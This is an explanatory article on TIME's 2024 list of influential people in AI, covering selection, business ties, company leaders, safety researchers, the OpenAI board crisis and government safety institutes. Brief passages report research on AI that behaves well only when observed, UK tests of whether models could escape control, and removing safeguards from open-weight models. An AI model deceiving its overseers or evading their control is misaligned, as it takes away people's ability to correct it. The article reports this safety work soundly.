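# The 2024 TIME100 AI list: who was named, who was new and what changed from 2023

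## How TIME chose the list and what it said about it

The TIME100 AI is an annual list of the 100 people whom TIME, the American news magazine, judges most influential in artificial intelligence (AI). TIME (2023) announced the first list on 7 September 2023. The second followed on 5 September 2024, and a third in 2025. The 2024 list includes the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, a US senator, several safety researchers, a Bollywood actor and a 15-year-old who campaigns against sexualized deepfakes, which are fake images made with AI. By TIME's count, 91 of the 100 had not been on the first list.

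The format comes from the TIME100, a general list of influential people that the magazine first ran in 1999 and has run every year since 2004. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, TIME's editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs (2023), explained why the editors thought AI needed its own list. He recalled a year of coverage that began with a February cover on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images and video) and by May included a cover on whether AI could mean the end of humanity. Jacobs argued that people are behind every technical advance and that TIME is at its best when reporting on people and influence. In the press release for the third list, TIME (2025) tied the 2023 launch more simply to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

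TIME uses "influence" to mean an effect on events, good or bad. It has long said that people enter its general list for changing the world, whatever the consequences, and Jacobs applied that idea to AI in 2023, when he called the first 100 "in many ways a map of the relationships and power centers" behind the technology. A place on the list does not certify that a person's work is sound, safe or technically important. TIME's *Eric Schmidt*, a profile from the 2024 list, bases its case for the former Google chief executive on his influence in Washington: he has a fortune of over $20 billion, chaired a national commission on AI, and spent a decade pressing the government to adopt the technology faster. It also mentions reports that Schmidt had quietly started a company to build AI-powered attack drones, and neither praises nor condemns the venture.

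TIME blurs the distinction in its own publicity by using the language of an award. It described the 2024 honorees as people "who are building our AI future" and as additions to a "community", which it gathers at dinners and conferences.

### The selection

Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed led the selection in 2024. According to Jacobs's letter, which TIME (2024) published with the list, editors and correspondents interviewed their sources in the field and asked the 2023 honorees whom to add. TIME (2024) also said in its press release that staff had solicited nominations and recommendations from industry leaders and "dozens of expert sources". The editors then chose 100 names. TIME mentions no public vote or outside jury. Bergengruen, Booth and 13 colleagues (2024) wrote the profiles in *The 100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence* for the print issue dated 16 September. Javed,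 who co-led the selection, also wrote the profile of Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD.

TIME described its selection process more fully in 2023. Jacobs wrote that year that staff had spent months taking recommendations and had cut hundreds of nominations down to 100. They interviewed nearly everyone they chose. Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led that first effort, said they were looking for industry leaders at the front of the boom, outsiders working on the ethics of AI, and people around the world using AI on social problems. In 2024, Jacobs did not say whom the staff were looking for, how many nominations came in, or how many honorees they had interviewed.

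TIME's method probably both helped and hindered newcomers. Asking industry leaders and the previous year's honorees for names favors people they already know. But Jacobs also wrote that the consultations were meant to find "the best new additions", so the editors were looking for newcomers from the start. Some of the list's turnover must come from that preference, but TIME gives no way to tell how much.

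TIME has published no criteria for influence and no weights for factors such as money, research or public office. It has not released the nominations or said who made them. It also has not said whether honorees could recommend colleagues, or how it handled staff members who had a stake in a candidate. Outsiders therefore cannot check why one person made the list and another did not. Herzlich (2024), in *No ‘Time’ for Musk*, treated Elon Musk's absence as a snub, given that he had launched the AI company xAI and its chatbot Grok. In its published account of the selection, TIME gives no reason for leaving out Musk or anyone else.

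The list is not ranked either. TIME's web page for it, *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024), puts Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai first, but the order seems to reflect how prominently TIME featured people. Pichai, Su and the futurist Ray Kurzweil are each listed first in one of the four categories, and TIME ran in-depth interviews with all three.

### The four categories

TIME sorts the honorees into Leaders, Innovators, Thinkers and Shapers.

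| Category | Honorees in 2024 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 15 | Sundar Pichai (Google), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Cari Tuna (the funder Open Philanthropy) |
| Innovators | 25 | Lisa Su (AMD), Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), Lina Khan (US Federal Trade Commission) |
| Thinkers | 24 | Yoshua Bengio (the Mila research institute), Jan Leike (Anthropic), Helen Toner (formerly on OpenAI's board) |
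| Shapers | 36 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Eric Schmidt (formerly Google), the actor Scarlett Johansson |

The category sizes come from Wu (2024), in *TIME Reveals the 2024 TIME100 AI List Highlighting Key Figures*, a short trade report. TIME's page names 15 Leaders and 25 Innovators, matching Wu's figures. The figures for Thinkers and Shapers come only from Wu, though the four numbers add up to 100.

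TIME refers throughout to 100 people, but its page's metadata gives the number of items as 99. Two people sharing one entry would explain the difference, though no shared entry is known on the 2024 list. The current version of the page dates from March 2026, so a profile may also have dropped out when TIME rebuilt its site.

The labels are loose, and TIME does not define them. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are Leaders. Amodei runs a direct competitor of both companies, but Wenxuecity (2024), a Chinese-language site that sorted the better-known names by category, lists him as a Shaper. Khan, a competition regulator, is an Innovator. Sasha Luccioni, who leads climate work at the AI company Hugging Face, is a Leader alongside the heads of Microsoft and Meta. The categories are therefore not a reliable guide to importance, or even to job type.

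### What Jacobs's letter argued

Jacobs opened the 2024 letter with two conversations he had on the same day. Pichai told him that bringing AI to Google's billions of users was "one of the biggest improvements we've done in 20 years." Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who is now president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, was alarmed that so much of AI depends on the infrastructure and decisions of a handful of large companies. Jacobs wrote that the purpose of the list is to put people like these two in dialogue.

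He called both of them honorees, which is true only if the 2023 and 2024 lists are counted together. Whittaker, whose criticism frames the 2024 letter, was on the 2023 list but not the 2024 one, and TIME appears to have published no profile of her in 2024. In her 2023 profile, TIME's *Meredith Whittaker*, she had already made much the same complaint, that a few companies take the unpaid labor of billions of hours online and "launder that as 'intelligence'".

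Jacobs's main claim in the letter was that the story had changed from the emergence of start-up labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 to the "outsize influence of a small number of tech giants" in 2024. The giants had this influence, he wrote, because the start-ups could not grow at their current speed without the giants' money and computing power. Jacobs gave no figures for this dependence, but the Leaders category fits his description. Nine of its 15 members come from large established companies: Google (Pichai and Hassabis), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC, the Japanese investor SoftBank, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Only Altman and Wang Xiaochuan, of the Chinese company Baichuan, run start-ups that build large AI models. The count depends on how TIME sorted people, since it listed Amodei as a Shaper and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French start-up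 Mistral AI, as an Innovator.

Jacobs also wrote about safety. He recounted how OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 "amid questions about his integrity" and how Altman then returned. Several of the company's senior safety staff had since left, he added, which had raised concern about the pace of development there and across the industry. He reported, without judging it, OpenAI's promise to be more cautious, and noted that it had set up a new safety committee. He also mentioned that TIME had named Altman its CEO of the Year for 2023 after the board fight, which suggests that the magazine's honors depend little on approval.

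Jacobs ended the letter by writing that the 2024 list shows what AI can do "when it moves out of the lab and into the world". He cited two Innovators: Zack Dvey-Aharon of the medical company AEYE Health, and Brett Adcock, whose company Figure develops humanoid robots. He did not say how many patients or customers either company had, so these examples do little to establish his claim. Other people on the list give it some support, such as Tekedra Mawakana, then co-chief executive of the driverless taxi company Waymo.

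### The cover

Klawe Rzeczy made the photo-illustration for the cover, a composite of 18 honorees. The first cover had shown 28. TIME (2024) identified all 18 by surname in the credit line:

- from the chip industry, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su and C.C. Wei of TSMC
- from other businesses, Sundar Pichai, Arthur Mensch, Steve Huffman of Reddit and the investor Vinod Khosla
- from research and education, Ray Kurzweil, Sara Hooker of Cohere for AI, and Kristen DiCerbo of the online school Khan Academy
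- from government and policy, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo, UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, Faisal Al Bannai of the United Arab Emirates, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, and Helen Toner
- from film and video, Scarlett Johansson, the Indian actor Anil Kapoor and the YouTuber Marques Brownlee

Huang is at the top of the 2024 cover. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were on the 2023 cover but are not on this one, and nobody on it worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. That fits a letter about chips and tech giants, although TIME did not explain how it chose the people on the cover.

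Johansson drew the most comment. Herzlich contrasted her prominence on the cover with Musk's exclusion from the list. Johansson's claim to influence comes from a dispute with OpenAI, which demonstrated a voice assistant in May 2024. Many listeners thought one of its voices, called Sky, sounded very like hers. Wenxuecity reports that Johansson said she was shocked and angry and demanded a detailed account of how OpenAI had made the voice, and that the company withdrew it. She had no part in building AI, but she made a leading developer change a product, which counts as influence by TIME's standard.

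### TIME's business ties

TIME does business with the industry whose people it was judging. Jacobs acknowledged this in the letter, writing that media companies "like TIME" were forming partnerships with leading AI companies, and that the consequences "will likely determine who appears on next year's list." He presumably meant the effect of such deals on AI as a whole, but the wording is awkward coming from the list's editor. TIME has a licensing agreement with OpenAI and discloses it on profiles.

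TIME also draws on the list for event speakers. It planned a TIME100 Impact Dinner in San Francisco for 16 September 2024. The main sponsor was the consulting company Cognizant, and the second was Northern Data Group, which sells computing capacity for AI. The speakers TIME announced were honorees, including Kak, Kurzweil and Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. From 17 to 19 September, TIME was to moderate talks at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, and hand out a special print edition of the TIME100 AI there. TIME did not state in its press release who paid for that edition.

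TIME's closest tie is to Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns the magazine with his wife, Lynne. The 2024 press release promotes the Dreamforce talks and includes Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist, among its highlights, but doesn't mention the ownership. TIME's *Silvio Savarese* does disclose it, in an italicized line at the end stating that Benioff is "co-chair and owner" of the magazine and chief executive of Salesforce. The three paragraphs above that line are favorable. They describe Salesforce's sales and customer-service software as the first of its kind, relay Savarese's account of a new Salesforce benchmark, and include no outside view of either.

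In the 2023 letter, Jacobs told readers that the Benioffs and Salesforce had both invested in AI companies and that TIME had disclosed those investments where relevant. The 2024 letter has no similar passage.

Nothing in TIME's account of the list, or in Herzlich's and Wu's reports on it, shows that any of these ties affected the selection. Some choices count against the idea that TIME was protecting a partner. Toner, for example, had served on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, and she is on the cover. Savarese's selection is harder to assess because he works for the magazine's owner. TIME disclosed the connection but has not said whether anyone took steps to keep it from influencing the decision. Without published criteria, readers cannot independently judge whether he would have made the list anyway.

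## Company executives and the researchers in and around their labs

TIME counts 40 chief executives, founders and co-founders on the 2024 list. Those who most affect the safety of advanced AI run companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. TIME's writers got some of them to discuss what could go wrong. Other profiles barely cover the subject, even when the executive was openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across most mental work.

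### The executives

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has the most worked-out position. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Dario Amodei* that he worries people could lose control of AI once it is smarter than they are. He thinks non-state groups could use it to make biological, chemical or cyber weapons well before then. He still believes that AI labs must build and experiment on the most powerful models to learn how to make them safe. His early research helped establish the "scaling laws", the finding that neural networks improve reliably with more data and computing power. Perrigo noted that as both become easier to get, AI becomes harder to hold back, even if it proves dangerous.

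Amodei's argument assumes that other companies would build equally powerful models anyway, and that Anthropic's safety lessons outweigh the pressure it adds to the race. He cannot show either in advance. Perrigo commented that the argument may be true but is "also good for business", since Anthropic expected nearly $850 million in revenue that year. Some evidence supports Amodei. Anthropic was the first company to state publicly that it had given the UK's AI Safety Institute early access to a model for testing. It was also the first to promise safety measures proportionate to a model's risks before training the model, and OpenAI and DeepMind later made similar promises. So one company can influence others to make voluntary commitments, though each company remains free to rewrite its own.

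Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AI to be the most beneficial technology ever if people build and apply it in the right way. Pillay (2024), in *Demis Hassabis*, wrote that Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with a 20-year plan for reaching AGI and considered the plan on track. Hassabis thought a system capable of "coming up with a new theory of physics" would probably need further breakthroughs. He was vague about what the wrong way would look like. He said society should discuss how it wants AI to change human relationships, and DeepMind would try to be a good role model.

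Five weeks after the list came out, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper, whom TIME lists as an Innovator, won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The biochemist David Baker won the other half. The Nobel Prize organization credits Hassabis with predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which matter for understanding disease and finding drugs. He and Jumper did this with a system called AlphaFold. Perrigo (2025) reports in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame* that Hassabis learned of the award 20 minutes before the public did.

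In a July 2024 article for the *Washington Post*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that democracies would need better cybersecurity and more investment in AI hardware to succeed against authoritarian states, and that they should work with China on global norms. Perrigo (2024), in *Sam Altman*, mentioned the article alongside Altman's reported search for up to $7 trillion to build a new manufacturer of AI chips. Altman's recommendations to governments were thus close to what his own company needed.

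The most searching interview was *Sundar Pichai* (2024), in which Perrigo questioned Google's chief executive. Several questions concerned AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google had begun to put above its search results. Language models sometimes invent facts, an error known as hallucination. Pichai said that Google reduces this by having the model summarize results the search engine has already ranked, whereas a chatbot would generate the answer itself. He put the remaining rate at "let's say, one in 10 million" but did not explain how Google had measured it. A few months earlier, users had found obvious mistakes in Overviews, including advice to put glue on pizza. Perrigo also asked whether it would be good for digital life to outcompete human life, a view that Google's co-founder Larry Page had allegedly defended in an argument with Elon Musk. Pichai did not answer yes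 or no, but said that he and the founders had not talked about it in those terms and that Google wanted to build technology that "empowers people".

Mustafa Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, the company's consumer AI unit, in March 2024. The main evidence in TIME's *Mustafa Suleyman* (2024) that he is concerned about risk is an open letter he signed in 2018, while at DeepMind, endorsing a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He had co-founded DeepMind and left in 2019 after staff accused him of bullying. He later apologized. His move to Microsoft was also controversial. Almost all the staff of his start-up, Inflection AI, went with him, and Microsoft agreed to a $650 million deal for access to Inflection's models. On 4 September, the day before TIME published the list, the UK's competition regulator concluded that the arrangement counted as a merger but raised no competition concerns.

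Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral AI, discussed regulation more than danger. In *Arthur Mensch* (Booth, 2024), he argued that laws such as the EU's AI Act should focus more on how people use AI and less on general-purpose models like Mistral's. The case for this is that the same model can draft a letter or screen job applicants, and only the second use calls for strict rules. But a business that buys access to a model can't easily find out what dangerous abilities the model has, whereas the developer can test for them before release. Mensch's proposal would also move legal duties from his company to its customers. Salesforce, whose chief executive co-owns TIME, had invested in both Mistral and Anthropic, and TIME discloses this on the two profiles.

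Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, chose to publish the weights of the company's Llama models, the learned numbers that make up a neural network, so that outsiders can build on them (Perrigo, *Mark Zuckerberg*, 2024). The decision has large consequences for safety, but Perrigo treated it mainly as a matter of competition, since it put pressure on rivals who charge for access. Supporters of open weights add that no single company should have a monopoly on the best technology. The main safety objection is that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and anyone who has them can train the safeguards away. Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta was also working toward AGI.

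Satya Nadella invested Microsoft's first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the partnership had grown to more than $13 billion by the time of the list. Perrigo (2024) wrote in *Satya Nadella* that Nadella was by then reducing Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI through a $16 million investment in Mistral and a team to build large language models inside Microsoft. The profile does not give his views on AI risk.

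Rohit Prasad, Amazon's head scientist for AGI, called AGI his "north star". He wrote in an email, quoted by Chow (2024) in *Rohit Prasad*, that how many years AGI takes does not matter and that the aim was "advanced, trusted and sustainable" AI. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, reported that Prasad would leave Amazon at the end of 2025. Boston University's *Rohit Prasad* lists the robotics company Boston Dynamics as his next employer.

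Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer. In *Mira Murati*, Chow (2024) reported her prediction that OpenAI's next text model would match a PhD student on some specific tasks and could arrive within a year. She had angered people in June by suggesting that some of the creative jobs AI would eliminate perhaps "shouldn't have been there in the first place". Murati announced later in September 2024 that she was leaving OpenAI, and in February 2025 she launched her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

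The two Chinese developers are Liang Rubo, chief executive of ByteDance, and Wang Xiaochuan, who founded and runs Baichuan. Feng singled out both in the *South China Morning Post* article *Time’s AI list names China’s cyberspace chief, ByteDance CEO among most influential*. ByteDance released its Doubao model in May 2024, and the chatbot overtook Baidu's ERNIE as the most popular in China. ByteDance says Doubao costs 99.8% less to run than OpenAI's GPT-4. Campbell (2024), in *Liang Rubo*, described Liang as preoccupied with falling behind. Liang had rebuked colleagues for being slow to see the technology's potential, and in January he urged them to "escape the gravity of mediocrity". Campbell presented US export controls as the main obstacle. ByteDance was investing $2 billion in an AI hub in Malaysia and negotiating with the American company Broadcom over the design of an advanced chip.

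### Chips and capital

Six of the 40 people TIME classes as Leaders or Innovators run companies that design chips, make them or supply the machinery to make them. Jensen Huang's Nvidia dominates the market for the processors that train AI models. Nvidia first sold these graphics processors to video gamers, and when machine learning engineers began buying them, Huang saw the opportunity sooner than many competitors. In *Jensen Huang*, Perrigo (2024) described a 2016 photograph of Huang hand-delivering an early Nvidia supercomputer to OpenAI, with the toast "To the future of computing and humanity" written on the casing in marker pen.

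Lisa Su runs the chip designer AMD, Nvidia's chief rival. C.C. Wei runs TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes both companies' most advanced chips. Christophe Fouquet runs ASML, the Dutch company that supplies TSMC with the machines that print the finest circuits. Jonathan Ross of Groq and Andrew Feldman of Cerebras sell processors built specifically for AI.

This concentration gives governments something to regulate. A ban on selling a particular chip is far easier to enforce than a ban on software, which is why US controls on China target hardware. The concentration also supports the argument in Jacobs's letter about the power of a few large companies.

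Masayoshi Son of SoftBank represents capital among the Leaders. Vinod Khosla, also an honoree, was an early investor in OpenAI.

Most of the other honorees from companies sell applications of AI. Aravind Srinivas runs the search company Perplexity, Victor Riparbelli runs the video company Synthesia, and Daphne Koller runs the drug-discovery company Insitro. Palmer Luckey founded the weapons maker Anduril, and Dan Neely's company, Vermillio, helps people protect their likeness from AI imitation.

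### Safety researchers inside the companies

TIME put Jan Leike, Chris Olah and Amanda Askell of Anthropic and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind among the Thinkers. All four work on alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend, but their approaches are very different.

Leike leads research on how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Developers now train models partly on human judgments of which answers are good. That method works less well when a model writes a program too long for anyone to check, because people can then reward only what looks right. One proposed remedy is to have other AI systems point out flaws to a human judge, but those systems may miss the same flaws as the model under review. Leike led a team working on this problem at OpenAI until May 2024, and his public reasons for leaving probably added as much to his influence that year as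 his research did.

Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, studies what happens inside neural networks. Their individual units are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. His team therefore trains a second, simpler network to break the activity down into "features", patterns that each correspond to one recognizable idea. In May 2024 Anthropic reported finding millions of them in one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model brought the bridge into almost every answer. This showed that the feature affects what the model does and does not merely correlate with mentions of the bridge. If researchers could find and test features for deception in the same way, they might catch a model that behaves well only under observation. They would first need to know that they had found all the relevant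 features, and in 2024 the Anthropic team acknowledged that its set was far from complete.

Askell, a philosopher by training, works on Claude's character, including how the model should handle disagreement, when it should admit doubt, and how to keep it from flattering users. In one method that Anthropic described in 2024, the model writes several answers to a question and ranks them by how well they fit a list of desired traits. Anthropic then trains the model on those rankings. This turns ethical questions into choices about training data and raises the issue of who should make them.

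Gabriel, also a philosopher, has argued that alignment has a technical part, getting values into a machine, and a normative part, deciding which values. Because people disagree deeply about morality, he looks for principles they could still accept as fair. In April 2024 he and a large group of colleagues published a long study of AI assistants that treats alignment as a relationship among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant that obeys its user perfectly can still be misaligned in this view, for example if it helps the user harass someone.

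Leike, Olah, Askell and Gabriel all depend on the companies whose products they are trying to make safe. Their jobs give them access to frontier models, which few outsiders have, but executives who face commercial pressure decide whether to release a model. OpenAI had tried to address that conflict through its board structure.

### The OpenAI board crisis and the departures

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and had a duty to the mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, not to investors. The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been honest with its members. The four directors behind the decision included Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had no stake in the company.

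The directors made Murati interim chief executive. The *New York Times* later reported that she had shared concerns about Altman's leadership with them beforehand. Chow quoted a March 2024 statement in which Murati said that she had already told Altman everything she told the board, and that she "fought their actions aggressively". Both accounts can be true, since she could have raised concerns about Altman without wanting him dismissed.

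Nadella then offered every OpenAI employee a job at Microsoft. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept, and Sutskever, who by then regretted his part, signed their letter. Perrigo judged that Nadella's offer essentially neutralized the board's threat. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they would have little left to govern if the staff moved to Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Altman was back within five days, as Bajekal, Perrigo and colleagues (2023) recounted in *CEO of the Year*. Toner and Sutskever both lost their board seats.

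Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had on several occasions given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said he had also tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that he thought too critical of OpenAI. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, replied that an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the firing. The firm attributed it to a breakdown of trust. This only partly conflicts with Toner's account, because her complaint was that directors could not oversee safety if they could not rely on what the chief executive told them. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot determine who is right.

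Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other in mid-May 2024. They had co-led the "superalignment" team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic the same month. He therefore has a stake in how the two companies compare on safety, though he made the criticism before announcing the move.

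Sutskever said little about his reasons. He founded Safe Superintelligence, which plans to build no other product until it has built a safe superintelligence. TIME, as quoted by the University of Toronto (2024), where Sutskever studied, called it at least the third AI company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to be started by insiders who believed they could build superintelligence themselves. Sutskever became its chief executive in July 2025.

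Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in the spring of 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize it. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about $2 million in equity, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024). The terms were confidential, so the public could not have known that a former employee had agreed to stay silent.

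Altman replied on X that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (shares employees have already earned) and never would. The company then released former employees from the clause. Kokotajlo therefore stood to keep his shares, but he had made his decision without that assurance. The dispute continued in July, when, as Perrigo noted, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements.

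In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the dangers of AI. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and know things about their systems that the public does not. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was not illegal. They asked companies to:

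- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts
- support a "culture of open criticism"
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

One objection is that employees could expose trade secrets or use safety as cover for a personal grievance. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, but did not say who would decide whether the internal channels had failed, which is what most disputes would be about. OpenAI said it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

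Kokotajlo told TIME that AI was rapidly approaching AGI and that he feared both catastrophe and the power AGI would give to whoever controlled it. "A sane civilization", he said, would not build the technology until it had a better idea of how to keep it safe. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI companies might lose control of their systems.

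OpenAI's main response to the resignations was a new safety committee, announced in late May 2024, to assess and strengthen the company's existing measures. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he would help review his own priorities, which Leike had criticized. He left the committee on 16 September, eleven days after TIME published the list. OpenAI then made it a board oversight body with the power to delay a model's release, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

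## Government officials, safety institutes and nonprofit leaders

OpenAI's safety committee reviewed its own company's models, but governments had by then begun to set up their own testing bodies. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the first AI Safety Summit, held in England in November 2023. The 2024 list includes the director of the American institute and two senior figures from the British one.

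### The two safety institutes

Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer, ran the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards. She was also a lead drafter of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, as NIST noted in *TIME Recognizes Elizabeth Kelly as one of the 100 most influential people* (2024). The order required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests.

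In an interview with TIME (*Elizabeth Kelly*, 2024), Kelly said that her institute took a broad view of safety, from privacy and fake images to national security. She saw no conflict between safety and innovation: "safety enables trust, which enables adoption, which enables innovation." Her argument is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as leaked data, but less convincing for a model that helps a stranger build a weapon, because the paying customer may lose nothing and has little reason to switch to a safer product.

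Kelly told TIME that she had the resources she needed, but she also quoted senators from both parties as saying "we gave you 10 million, but it should have been 100 million". The British institute had started with £100 million. Kelly relied on partners, including a consortium of 280 members and the UK, which had agreed to joint testing. A week before TIME published the list, OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to give her institute access to major new models before and after release.

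Asked what a Trump presidency would mean for this work, Kelly called the science of AI safety "a fundamentally bipartisan issue" and pointed to a pending bill that would have given the institute a basis in law, but Congress did not pass it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Kelly left the following month. She later joined Anthropic. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security risks and American competitiveness. Kelly was partly right. The government kept a body that tests frontier models, but it dropped much of her broad definition of safety. On its August 2026 list, TIME (2026) names NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as CAISI's acting head.

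Jade Leung took a large pay cut in October 2023 when she left OpenAI to become chief technology officer of the UK institute. She said in TIME's *Jade Leung* (2024) that a public body outside the companies that build AI should decide how to govern it. Her main job was to design tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The institute was also developing what TIME called "more speculative" tests of whether an AI system could escape its designers' control.

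The institute had published test results for five unnamed models in May 2024. Its testers put expert-written chemistry and biology questions to the models, and several answered about as well as people with PhDs. The models could solve simple cybersecurity puzzles at high-school level but struggled with university-level ones. To study loss of control, the testers gave models software tools and had them work on tasks unaided, reasoning that a system needs to carry out long plans by itself before it can evade people who want to stop it. Two of the models completed short tasks but failed at more complex ones.

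By September 2024 the institute had tested two models before their release, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TIME did not name the other. Leung called the institute "the best single place" to have a model evaluated across several kinds of risk. That may have been true, but few other organizations were attempting this work, and the institute had a short record.

Geoffrey Irving joined the institute after eight years in industry, including at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2018, he and two OpenAI colleagues, one of them Dario Amodei, proposed supervising AI through debates between two systems. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), he said that alignment is solvable, but that researchers were making slow progress while AI advanced quickly. Companies might therefore build very powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them. He thought commercial pressure made it hard for a lab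 to put safety first even if it wanted to, so he turned to "coordination instead".

Evaluations by the institute and others had so far found only limited risks, so Irving worked on what the institute should do if a test found a serious danger. It might ask for strong evidence that a company's safeguards worked, or recommend how the company should release the model, but it could not enforce either. AI companies had voluntarily promised early access, and TIME noted that the promises were not binding. Irving thought the prospect of regulation had already motivated many companies to cooperate, but a company could still refuse access to the model that most needed testing, or ignore the findings.

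The Labour government elected in July 2024 had said it would put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, which could have given the institute such powers, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI that year.

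### Biden's officials and Congress

Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, had more direct power over AI than anyone else in Biden's cabinet. The executive order assigned much of its work to her department, and TIME's *Gina Raimondo* (2024) credits her with a central role in setting up Kelly's institute. She also controlled the rules restricting chip exports to China and billions of dollars in subsidies for American chip factories. On 9 September, four days after the list came out, her department proposed that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter on their training runs, safety tests and security.

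Raimondo told TIME that she worried "a lot" about such powerful technology in the wrong hands, citing cybercrime and bioterrorism. Her solution was for the US to always keep its lead. A lead helps against a hostile government, because rivals have weaker systems and the US has more time to prepare defenses. It helps much less against a criminal who uses an American model, or against a model that its American developer can't control. Trying to stay ahead may even lead developers to spend less time on testing.

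Arati Prabhakar directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a post with influence over the president but little authority over companies. About six months before Biden signed the order, she showed him ChatGPT. They asked it to explain an obscure legal case to a first grader, then to write a legal brief and a song, as Booth recounted in *Arati Prabhakar* (2024). Biden quickly moved on to how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. Like Kelly, Prabhakar thought people would not use AI they didn't trust. She saw AI as a strategic competition with China but thought the two countries could agree on some things, particularly safety standards.

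Raimondo and Prabhakar left office when Biden did. The Commerce Department never finalized its reporting rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a rule issued in Raimondo's last weeks in office that would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world.

Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, co-founded the Senate's AI Caucus in 2019 and was one of four senators who published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense, but left most of the rules on safety to Senate committees. Heinrich also co-wrote bills to fund AI research, protect journalists' work from use without consent, and measure AI's environmental effects, but Congress passed none of them before its term ended in January 2025. He told Chow, in *Martin Heinrich* (2024), that it would be "unwise" to delay guardrails on AI, as Congress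 had done with the internet and social media.

### SB 1047 in California

California came closer to passing a law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to California Compute's *Sen. Scott Wiener*. Both houses had passed it by the end of August, so it was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision when TIME published the list.

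The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. A developer would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor to check it every year from 2026
- be able to shut the model down completely
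- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- let employees report dangers without retaliation

The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. The bill would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers and start-ups.

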